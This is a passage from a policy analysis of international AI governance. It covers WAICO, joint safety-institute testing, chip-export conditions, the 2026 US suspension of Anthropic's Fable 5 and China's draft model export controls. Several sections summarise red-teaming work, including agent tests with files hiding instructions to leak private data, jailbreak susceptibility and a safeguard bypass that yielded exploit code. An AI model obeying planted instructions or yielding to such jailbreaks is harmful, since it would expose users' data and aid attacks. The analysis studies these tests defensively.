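The training pledge is also smaller than it sounds. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, describes it as a pledge to train 5,000 experts, whereas Financial Express reports "training and seminar opportunities". A seminar of a few days does not produce an expert, and one official could take up several places. Even if the pledge does mean 5,000 experts, that is 1,000 a year over five years. If all of them came from China's 37 partners in WAICO, each partner would get about 27 places a year. The pledge covers developing countries in general, so the real figure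 will be lower. A few dozen well-chosen people could staff a testing office in a small country, but a government would not rewrite its AI policy to keep its access to the training.

The cooperation centres are an example of the outside-option problem. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and Financial Express names it among the countries the centres are meant to serve. It was not among WAICO's 37 signatories in August, and it joined Pax Silica in February. If India can use a centre without joining WAICO, a WAICO member that ignored a safety guideline could keep using one too. Ethiopia, for example, would still have access through both BRICS and the African Union. In the earlier inequality, A is almost as large as B, so WAICO can threaten to withhold very little.

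China could attach safety conditions to its own pledges, and nothing in the WAICO agreement appears to prevent this. Access to the weather system would be a poor choice for such a condition. China can presumably cut off a partner, but few recipients would believe it would leave people without storm warnings because their government had not done the required AI testing. Training places would be more suitable, since China could allot them each year and give more to ministries that had put earlier graduates to work. None of the accounts of Xi's speech mentions such a condition.

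### Development body or instrument of Chinese influence

Observers disagree about WAICO's purpose, and that purpose affects how it might treat safety. China presents it as a remedy for exclusion. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi said it answers "the call of the Global South". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but he argued for broad participation in AI governance, not for any particular set of powers.

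The most systematic support for this reading comes from Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a mapping study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They compared 15 international AI bodies and documents and scored the emphasis that each places on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores into one index:

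orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the network of AI safety institutes −1 and the UN's Dialogue and Panel 0. WAICO scored +2, the same as a statement by the BRICS countries. When Guey and colleagues compared these scores with breadth of membership, only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a lean toward sovereignty and development. They conclude that WAICO fills a gap, because no existing organisation of general scope is open to every state without a test of values and puts development first.

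The agreement supports the part about membership. The index is less informative about safety, because its formula counts safety against development. A body with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2, the same as WAICO. WAICO could therefore have received its score whether it ignores safety or takes it seriously. The Chinese action plan on which the coding is partly based does list "safety and controllability" among its principles. The study dates from June 2026, before the agreement was signed, and gave WAICO one point out of five for how much of its institutional structure was in place. The agreement has since added a secretariat and rules on voting and funding, at least on paper.

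Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that institutions shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together. He thinks WAICO could spread Chinese norms without replacing the UN's forums, if its members got used to China's approach within WAICO and then promoted it elsewhere. In his view, that approach in practice means deferring to state control of information.

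Article 3 has WAICO coordinate rules and standards and contribute to the UN process, which are the functions Caster's mechanism needs. Ma's 2025 remark that guidelines would come first is also consistent with it. But the agreement gives China no evident means of imposing its preferences. Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia have their own views on AI, and Kenya also belongs to the Western-led testing network. WAICO has not published any guidelines yet. When it does, the best test of Caster's mechanism will be to compare the first guidelines with existing Chinese standards and see whether members repeat the guidelines' language at the UN.

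Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Bratislava-based think tank on Asia, thinks it is a mistake to start from norms. To her, WAICO looks mostly like a grouping of AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. If Chinese norms spread, she expects them to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model adopts whatever safeguards the developer put into it, without any discussion of principles.

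Her reading fits the record to date best of the four. Every concrete benefit announced so far comes from China through channels that predate WAICO. The matching platform and the provision for project revenue also suggest an organisation built for deals. Her claim about how norms spread is harder to check, and open-weight models complicate it because users can remove the safeguards.

Vaknin, writing for the Institute for National Security Studies in Israel, goes further and calls WAICO a mechanism for spreading Chinese technology and deepening China's influence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 just before the July conference, and Vaknin treats the model and the organisation as parts of one strategy. As more developers in a country build on Chinese models, switching to others becomes harder. That would leave the country with worse alternatives and give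 the supplier more leverage over time. The agreement neither confirms nor rules this out. It doesn't require members to buy Chinese technology, but China is by far the strongest potential supplier on the platform. Any resulting leverage would belong to China and its companies, and WAICO could use it only if they agreed.

Blablová's and Vaknin's accounts both suggest that the safety of Chinese models matters more than the safety rules of the countries that receive them. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones, and she thinks WAICO could do some good by encouraging stricter tests. The recipients might have a little leverage too. If 37 governments agreed through the Council to buy only models that had passed a common test, Chinese developers that wanted their business would have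 a reason to pass it. But a government that wants a cheap or free model may not be a demanding customer, and members would need to agree on the test and have people who could run it.

### Sovereignty and open membership

WAICO's commitment to national sovereignty helps to explain both why it has grown quickly and why it has little influence over its members. Guey and colleagues write that WAICO accepts "normative thinness as the price of breadth". A government that joins doesn't have to be a democracy, accept outside review of its human-rights record or choose between China and the United States. This has brought in states such as Belarus and Myanmar, which would have trouble joining a values-based club, along with democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's territory and population.

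The principle fairly directly limits the conditions WAICO can set, because a state that joined on the understanding that nobody would judge its domestic policies can treat a safety review as a breach. The founders' complaint about American policy makes conditions even harder to impose. Xi warned in his conference speech against "overstretching the national security concept", as The Business Times reports, and was referring to Washington's restrictions on technology. An Iranian foreign ministry official told the Beijing meeting that all countries should have fair and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, and he condemned "unilateral coercive measures". If WAICO cut off a member's computing time for failing to test its models, the member could quote both men in its objection.

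States can keep their sovereignty and still accept conditions, because accepting an obligation is an exercise of sovereignty. A programme that members are free to join can therefore have strict terms. China has said that AI should stay under human control, and according to Chatham House, Xi called in July for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen security. A voluntary WAICO scheme in which members reported serious AI incidents, and in return received other members' reports and help with their own incidents, would be consistent with both commitments. As a sanction, the Secretariat could stop sending reports to any member that never filed its own.

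Such a scheme would mainly attract governments that already wanted to report incidents. A government with something to hide could stay out and lose only access to the reports, while keeping its seat, its vote and its access to China's training places.

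## Training, testing and shared standards

WAICO mainly promises its members training, which gives a body almost no leverage once the course is over. Training can still influence safety if attendees later change what their governments do.

### From a course to an enforced rule

An AI training programme can do fairly well at every stage and still change little. For a course to lead to an enforced test, an official in a health ministry, for example, has to learn how to read a model evaluation, and the ministry has to keep her in a job where she uses that skill. Somebody then has to write a test into a rule or a tender, and a regulator has to apply it to a supplier that would rather skip it. Nobody knows the real odds, but if each of these four steps had a 70% chance of success, only about a quarter of such courses would lead to an enforced test.

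The training may not cover safety. Sam Daws, who advises the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that capacity-building works best when it follows the priorities of individual governments, such as food security, health, smart cities and digital government services. That is sensible advice for a development programme, but learning to run a crop-disease model doesn't teach an official to judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

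Staff may also leave. Kenya had four credited authors in each of two international testing exercises in 2025, apparently the same four people, judging by the author lists. This continuity is valuable, but Kenya would lose half of that experience if two of them resigned.

The people who receive training may not be the ones who write their country's AI rules. In June 2025, according to Techweez (2025), Kenya took on outside partners for its national AI policy, including the companies MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems and a local think tank, KICTANet. Companies that sell AI systems have an interest in which tests a national policy requires, and a ministry without its own evaluators can't easily tell when their advice is self-serving.

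Finally, a government needs an office to apply the rules it adopts. Going by the record of the EU's new members, an international body should give more weight to whether a ministry creates permanent posts than to how many people it sends to Shanghai for training.

Organisers usually report whatever is easiest to count. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a Tsinghua University podcast, includes China's 5,000 training places among the "landmark outcomes" of the July conference, but the number of places doesn't show whether the training changed what ministries do. To measure that, China could distribute some of the places by lottery if too many ministries applied, then compare two years later how many of the winning and losing ministries had tested a model before buying it.

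### What the safety institutes tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science trains people mostly by having them work together. Its members have published three joint exercises, designed mainly to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Who else took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Other members gave unspecified input | Llama 3.1 405B on maths, reading and multilingual questions |
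| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya | Two unnamed models in nine languages |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | United Kingdom, Australia, EU | Canada, Kenya, South Korea | Two unnamed open-source models on 119 challenges |

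(The February exercise also had a hacking part, which Britain led.)

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows why reading an evaluation takes skill. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the American institute measured the model's accuracy at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%. The three institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how each program picked out the model's final answer and to the limit on how much text the model could produce while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. This is the clearest measured change in an institute's own work in any of the exercises, and it took only weeks.

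On a reading test, the same model scored 82.7 when the American institute tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when Britain's did. The institutes had deliberately written different instructions, and the Americans had put more effort into theirs. A ministry that required a score of 80 would have accepted the model on the American result and rejected it on the other two. A rule that sets a pass mark for a test must therefore specify how to run the test.

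*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the languages exercise, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Native speakers and a separate AI model then graded two models' answers. On average, the native speakers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. In Swahili, the gap between the models reached 31 percentage points in one category.

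The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. Even a carefully translated test can be wrong for another country. The Canadian team pointed out that one prompt assumed that copyright protected T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A country that copies a foreign test may therefore need legal review as well as translation.

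The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The part on fraud and data leaks used 156 simulated tasks per language (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some asked the agent directly to commit fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one passed 23%.

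An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some harmless tasks, if it couldn't work the tools, so a pass rate of 46% doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 54%. The two AI judges disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and generally disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges also tended to be too lenient, so a Kenyan regulator that relied on them would probably approve some agents that a Kiswahili speaker would fail.

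A small institute could save money by running a smaller version of the hacking test. The testers gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. But the results stopped becoming more certain after about five attempts, and the models gained little from using more than a million tokens per attempt. With those lower limits, an institute would need at most 5 million tokens per challenge instead of 25 million. The saving may not apply to newer models, which could make better use of longer attempts.

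### What participants could do afterwards

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to classify the role of each of the ten member institutes. They distinguish between the authority to decide what to test and how, and control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. The institutes that led each exercise had both. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

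Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is rich, so poverty alone can't explain the pattern. Either country may have preferred to specialise in languages, and Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may leave out work that participants did.

They find no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests, but Kenya hardly needs one for the languages exercise. Singapore put the prompts and scoring tools on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, and both models were open-weight, so a Kenyan team with rented hardware could repeat the Kiswahili test without asking permission. The fraud test would be harder to repeat in full because one of its two models was closed and its developer could refuse access.

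Publishing the prompts also limits the network's influence over its members, because it can't deny a member prompts that anyone can download. It can still leave a member out of the next exercise, where members agree on methods and learn from each other's mistakes.

The nearest thing to evidence on longer-term outcomes is Adan and colleagues' review of 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. All 12 ran on grants, free computing credits or other resources that expire. None documented a lasting combination of its own computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own. African participants had a high degree of independence, with control over the design and the resources, in only two projects, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one by South African universities.

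Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small and includes only projects with good public documentation, but it gives some idea of what was missing. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours of processor time. A study led from Barcelona, which tested a model on ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Its African co-authors collected the images, while the design and analysis took place in Spain. More hardware would not have changed this division of work, but training African analysts and giving them responsibility for part of the study might have.

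### Kenya's two memberships

Kenya belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO agreement, so it can compare what each side offers.

| | Testing network | WAICO and China |
|---|---|---|
| What Kenya can get | Joint work with experienced testers, shared methods, authorship | Training places from China; joint research and introductions to suppliers through WAICO, once it is running |
| Main subject | How to evaluate models | Access to AI and its use, with safety as one aim among several |
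| Results so far | Ten fraud tasks and two Kiswahili analyses | None public |
| What the provider could withhold | A place in the next exercise | Training places (China) or a part in a project (WAICO) |

The two offers complement each other fairly well. China's training could help ministries use AI, and the network's exercises could help them check the systems they buy. A government can accept both, and neither body has asked Kenya to choose.

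Neither offer has given Kenya much practice with the most severe risks. Its own tasks in the network covered fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are serious but much less dangerous than a biological weapon or an agent outside human control. Its staff did help analyse the hacking tests, the closest of the three exercises to the dangerous-capability tests that frontier developers run. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, praise the Kiswahili agent tests as methodologically serious. But they warn that readers could mistake these tests for an assessment of AI safety in Kiswahili as a whole, when gaps remain in material on harmful content and jailbreaks.

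Kenya also has other partners. One of its universities, JKUAT, became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity development in July 2026, according to the university. Kenya, India and Italy signed a letter of intent on developing AI platforms at a summit in New Delhi the same year, according to NE Herald. Kenya therefore has good alternatives for general training, and a threat from WAICO or China to withhold places would put little pressure on it. Work alongside the British and Singaporean testers is harder to replace, so it is probably the part of this help most likely to give a body leverage over Kenya's safety practices, if any part could.

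The network could, for example, let Kenya lead the fraud part of the next exercise if its government agreed to use the resulting test in public procurement. Adan and colleagues would object, because they argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part as a basic condition of joint testing. Under their proposal, the network could no longer offer a leading role as a reward, but in Kenya's case this looks like the better choice. Kenya has already shown that it wants to do this work, and the experience of running a test would help it more than pressure would.

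### How standards spread through purchases

A ministry can adopt a foreign safety standard without anyone asking it to. Suppose it wants to buy an AI system to check applicants' identity documents. The official drafting the tender needs a safety requirement and copies a foreign one that a likely supplier already meets. That supplier attaches an existing test report, while its competitors must pay for a new test. A second ministry reuses the tender because its system must work with the first ministry's, and a few years later the regulator turns the familiar requirement into a rule.

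Standards for connecting systems spread most easily through purchases because buyers need them immediately. A city whose traffic cameras use one data format has a practical reason to buy a control room that reads it, but not to ask for a dangerous-capability test, since the control room works equally well without one. Purchases will therefore do little for frontier safety unless buyers deliberately require such tests.

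Two Chinese academics give different views of China's technical assistance in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects developing countries' economic and technological ties to China to deepen as they adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and technical standards. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University says that seeing the assistance as an attempt to impose China's values is a "far-fetched fantasy". Both could be right, because Xue is talking about China's motives and Hao's prediction doesn't depend on them. Even a supplier with no political aims would rather sell to a ministry whose tenders match its products. Neither academic offers data on which standards the recipients have adopted.

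Which standard the drafter copies may depend on price. The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, gives each national delegation an equal vote. But it works slowly, typically revises a standard only every five years, and keeps most of its texts behind a paywall, as Fort notes. The testing network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is free to read. A ministry with little money or time will probably use the free guide, or whatever document its supplier sends.

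Fort sees a trade-off in who writes the standards. A small group of like-minded countries can work quickly and has the expertise to set safety thresholds for frontier models, but other countries may not regard its thresholds as legitimate. A committee open to every country has more legitimacy but is slower and has less expertise. Fort suggests a group that includes both the United States and China for subjects such as incident response plans. Sam Daws thinks China could take part in the testing network's meetings. If it did, a country like Kenya would be less likely to receive conflicting testing methods from the network and its Chinese suppliers.

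### When training is enough

An obvious objection to all this is that a government can attend every course, take part in every joint test and then do nothing. Training contains no penalty. The reply, already familiar from the debate about why states comply with treaties, is that it lowers the cost of complying. In the earlier inequality, however, a government that faces no threat never complies at any cost above zero, because the only thing it stands to gain is keeping the benefit. Real governments sometimes want the safety practice itself. If V is the value they place on it, they comply when

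V + p × (B − A) > C

and with no threat at all, when V is greater than C.

In the earlier example, training cut the cost of a testing office from 25 to 10. A government that values the office at 15 will therefore set it up after the training without being threatened, but one that values it at 5 still won't. To persuade that second government, the provider would need to threaten it with an expected loss of more than 5. If non-compliance raised the chance of losing the benefit by 20 percentage points, the benefit would have to be worth over 25 more than the best substitute.

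Training does not reduce the commercial cost of delaying a national developer. If the government puts that cost at 40, and training cuts the cost of the office from 25 to 10, the total falls from 65 to 50. A government that values the tests at 15 still will not require them.

Training can also make evasion easier. An official who has learned that better instructions can raise a score by nine points knows how to help a favoured supplier pass. Publishing the instructions along with the score would make this harder, because another institute could then rerun the test.

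Training alone is therefore most likely to work where a government would itself benefit from the practice and mainly lacks the skills. Testing for fraud in Kiswahili is a good example, since the victims would be largely in East Africa and Kenya chose to write those tasks. Training is less likely to be enough for tests of whether AI models help with biological weapons. An epidemic could start anywhere, so most of the benefit of one country's testing would go to people in other countries, and its government has less reason to pay for the tests, however well trained its staff are.

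## Access to compute and models

Computing power and models can give a provider much more leverage than training does, because a cloud company can close a customer's account in seconds. The amount of leverage depends on the form in which a country gets the computing power or models.

### Four forms of access

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to sort patients' messages by urgency. It could import chips and build its own data centre, rent computing time from a cloud company, subscribe to a hosted model, or download an open-weight model.

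| Benefit | Can the provider exclude non-payers? | Can it revoke access? | Can it observe use? | Who holds the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | Yes, before delivery | No, but it can stop support and new deliveries | Hardly, without inspections or reports | The buyer, for chips already installed |
| Rented cloud compute | Yes | Yes, at once | Partly: who uses how many chips, and for how long | The cloud company and the governments it answers to |
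| Hosted model | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | The developer or host, and its government |
| Open weights | No, after publication | No | No | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

A seller of chips, computing time or hosted access to models can refuse a customer who hasn't met a safety condition as easily as one who hasn't paid. The publisher of an open-weight model can't, because anyone can copy the file. The licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer then has to find the people who break it and sue them, probably in another country.

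If a country breaks a condition of supply, the exporter can stop sending spare parts, software updates and newer chips, but the effect builds slowly because the chips already installed keep working. If chip performance for a given price doubles every two years, then four years after the cutoff the country's neighbours will be able to buy four times as much computing power for the same money, but by then the government that broke the condition may have left office.

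A cloud company can end a contract immediately. It also knows how many chips each customer uses, so it can notice a very large training run without looking at the customer's data. If the data centre is on the recipient's territory, the company can still disable accounts from abroad, but the local government can seize the building.

Hosted models allow the finest control because the provider can refuse one kind of request and answer the rest. For instance, when Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks a cybersecurity request, it passes the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

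Nobody can take back model weights that have been downloaded, but a user still needs hardware to run them. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model needs at least four such servers. A ministry that rents those servers can therefore lose the ability to run a free model even though it still has the weights.

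### What Washington asked of the Gulf states

Governments have attached conditions to chip exports for longer than to model access. The American chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia give a fair idea of what a government asks for when it has a near-monopoly on a benefit.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The two companies consulted the American and Emirati governments and signed an assurance agreement, in which they promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The New York Times reported that G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

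The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have replaced such one-off bargains with a general scheme. It set no cap on advanced chips for 18 close allies and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 each over the first few years. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. Data-centre operators could get more chips if they met detailed standards for physical and computer security. The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control.

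The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it applied, saying it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The administration returned to individual deals. That month, the UAE agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to align its national security rules more closely with Washington's. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026, Washington reportedly eased its chip rules for the UAE again, after the UAE supported it in the conflict with Iran.

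These conditions fall into three groups. Security conditions keep chips and models away from thieves and adversaries. Political alignment conditions bring the recipient closer to American foreign and commercial policy. The third group covers frontier safety practices.

| Arrangement | Security | Political alignment | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Safeguards on shared technology | Removal of Chinese equipment | A "responsible AI" promise, details unpublished |
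| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Data-centre standards, control of closed weights | A larger quota for governments that follow American controls | Protection of weights |
| UAE agreement, May 2025 | Measures against diversion of chips | Investment in the United States, similar security rules | None published |
| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | Security and reporting | None published | None published |
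| UAE easing, July 2026 (reported) | Unclear | Support in the Iran conflict | None reported |

None of the published terms requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, hold back a release or report an AI incident. At most two conditions belong in the last column: G42's promise on responsible AI, which outsiders can't assess, and the protection of model weights. Protecting weights counts as a frontier safety practice, but the requirement was mainly meant to keep China from getting the models, and it ended with the rule.

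The Gulf deals show that access to chips can secure large concessions. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers, and so lost money and an alternative source of technology. The same chips could plausibly have secured a testing requirement too. But the United States could make only a limited number of demands, and it used its leverage on China and investment. To use this leverage for safety, an international body would have to persuade the United States to drop some of those demands, or to add a safety condition that might make the deal less attractive to the buyer.

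The abandoned rule's one advantage over the deals that replaced it was that any government could read it and learn what it had to do to get more chips. The UAE's progress mostly shows other governments that it helps to be rich and useful to the US government.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The best evidence on access to models is the American directive of June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

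Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June that barred every foreign national from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

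The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

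Anthropic thought the danger was slight. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

#### Was it an export?

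The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Nairobi uses its hosted model. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But the user of a hosted model never sees the weights, source code or design. The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as release.

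The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet export rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. The comparison seems sound, although distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

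A company filed a lawsuit on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. Washington has firm legal authority over chips but can't switch them off once they are abroad. Its authority over hosted models is much weaker, although a company can switch those off in minutes. The weaker authority was enough in June because Anthropic complied first.

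#### How it ended

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme had to wait while the company discussed wider access with the government.

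In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter doesn't define a breach and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

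Anthropic published a longer list of measures. It trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests and answers), which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff to help with the tests. It also began developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks by four criteria: how much capability they unlock, for how many tasks, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

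A government obtained these frontier safety practices by cutting off access, which makes this the clearest case of the mechanism in this field. The size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic says its commitments partly reflect nearly two years of earlier cooperation with the government on testing. The new classifier also blocked something that, according to the company, weaker models could do anyway.

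But the pressure fell on the developer. Foreign users lost access to the models regardless of what their governments did about AI safety, and no foreign government could have restored it by adopting a testing rule. In the earlier compliance rule, p was zero for these governments. Washington could have used the same restriction to set conditions for them, for example by first readmitting countries that agreed to investigate misuse, but it doesn't appear to have tried.

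#### Reactions abroad

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said that the suspension had affected customers in both countries and drawn attention to technological sovereignty, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Critics argued that the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

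Both reactions concern the outside option. A government that sees a provider cut off loyal customers without warning has good reason to build or find a substitute. One 18-day interruption probably has a small effect, since most users could fall back on Opus 4.8. The effect would grow if interruptions became common, and there were signs of that. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to a limited group of partners that the administration had approved.

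### China's draft controls on exported models

China's best models long seemed outside anyone's control, because their developers published the weights. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed to change that by adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Six of the 23 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The public could comment until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

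The proposed ban covers, among other things, AI that can generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The licensing rule matters more for open weights. It covers the weights, source code and design of any model that meets one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines in detail:

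- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualify, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could avoid this threshold by making its model slightly smaller.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public leaderboard for performance, number of requests, safety or another measure. The draft doesn't name the leaderboards, and they often disagree.

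Under the last threshold, a developer could need an export licence only because its model was one of the ten safest in the world. The draft would also restrict some highly accurate tools for detecting AI-generated content and for finding software vulnerabilities. An organisation such as WAICO might well want to share these tools with its members, but it would need the Commerce Ministry's permission.

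#### What the draft would mean for open weights

The draft controls depend heavily on how a model reaches its foreign user. People abroad would not need a licence to use a Chinese model through an app or a network connection, or to run a lightweight version on a local device. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology already public through open-source release is exempt, so the draft would not recall copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

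It is unclear how licensing would affect the next model's release. The ministries have said that open-source releases of restricted technology could receive "automatic" licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that China has no established procedure for issuing such licences for technology. For goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. He expects the authorities to monitor releases but obstruct few of them, since open models are central to China's AI strategy. But he thinks the ministries have given themselves the power to delay or block a release whenever they choose.

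One part of the scheme has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to foreigners, and must state who will use it and for what. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Neither company had confirmed this. If it is true, registration is quick, at least for companies the government wants to succeed.

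The table of four benefits therefore needs a qualification. Nobody can cut off access to model weights that are already public, but Beijing is acquiring the power to keep foreign users from getting weights that aren't public yet. Those users can't be sure that they will be able to download the next version of a model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the example of Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

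#### Whether the draft has changed safety practices

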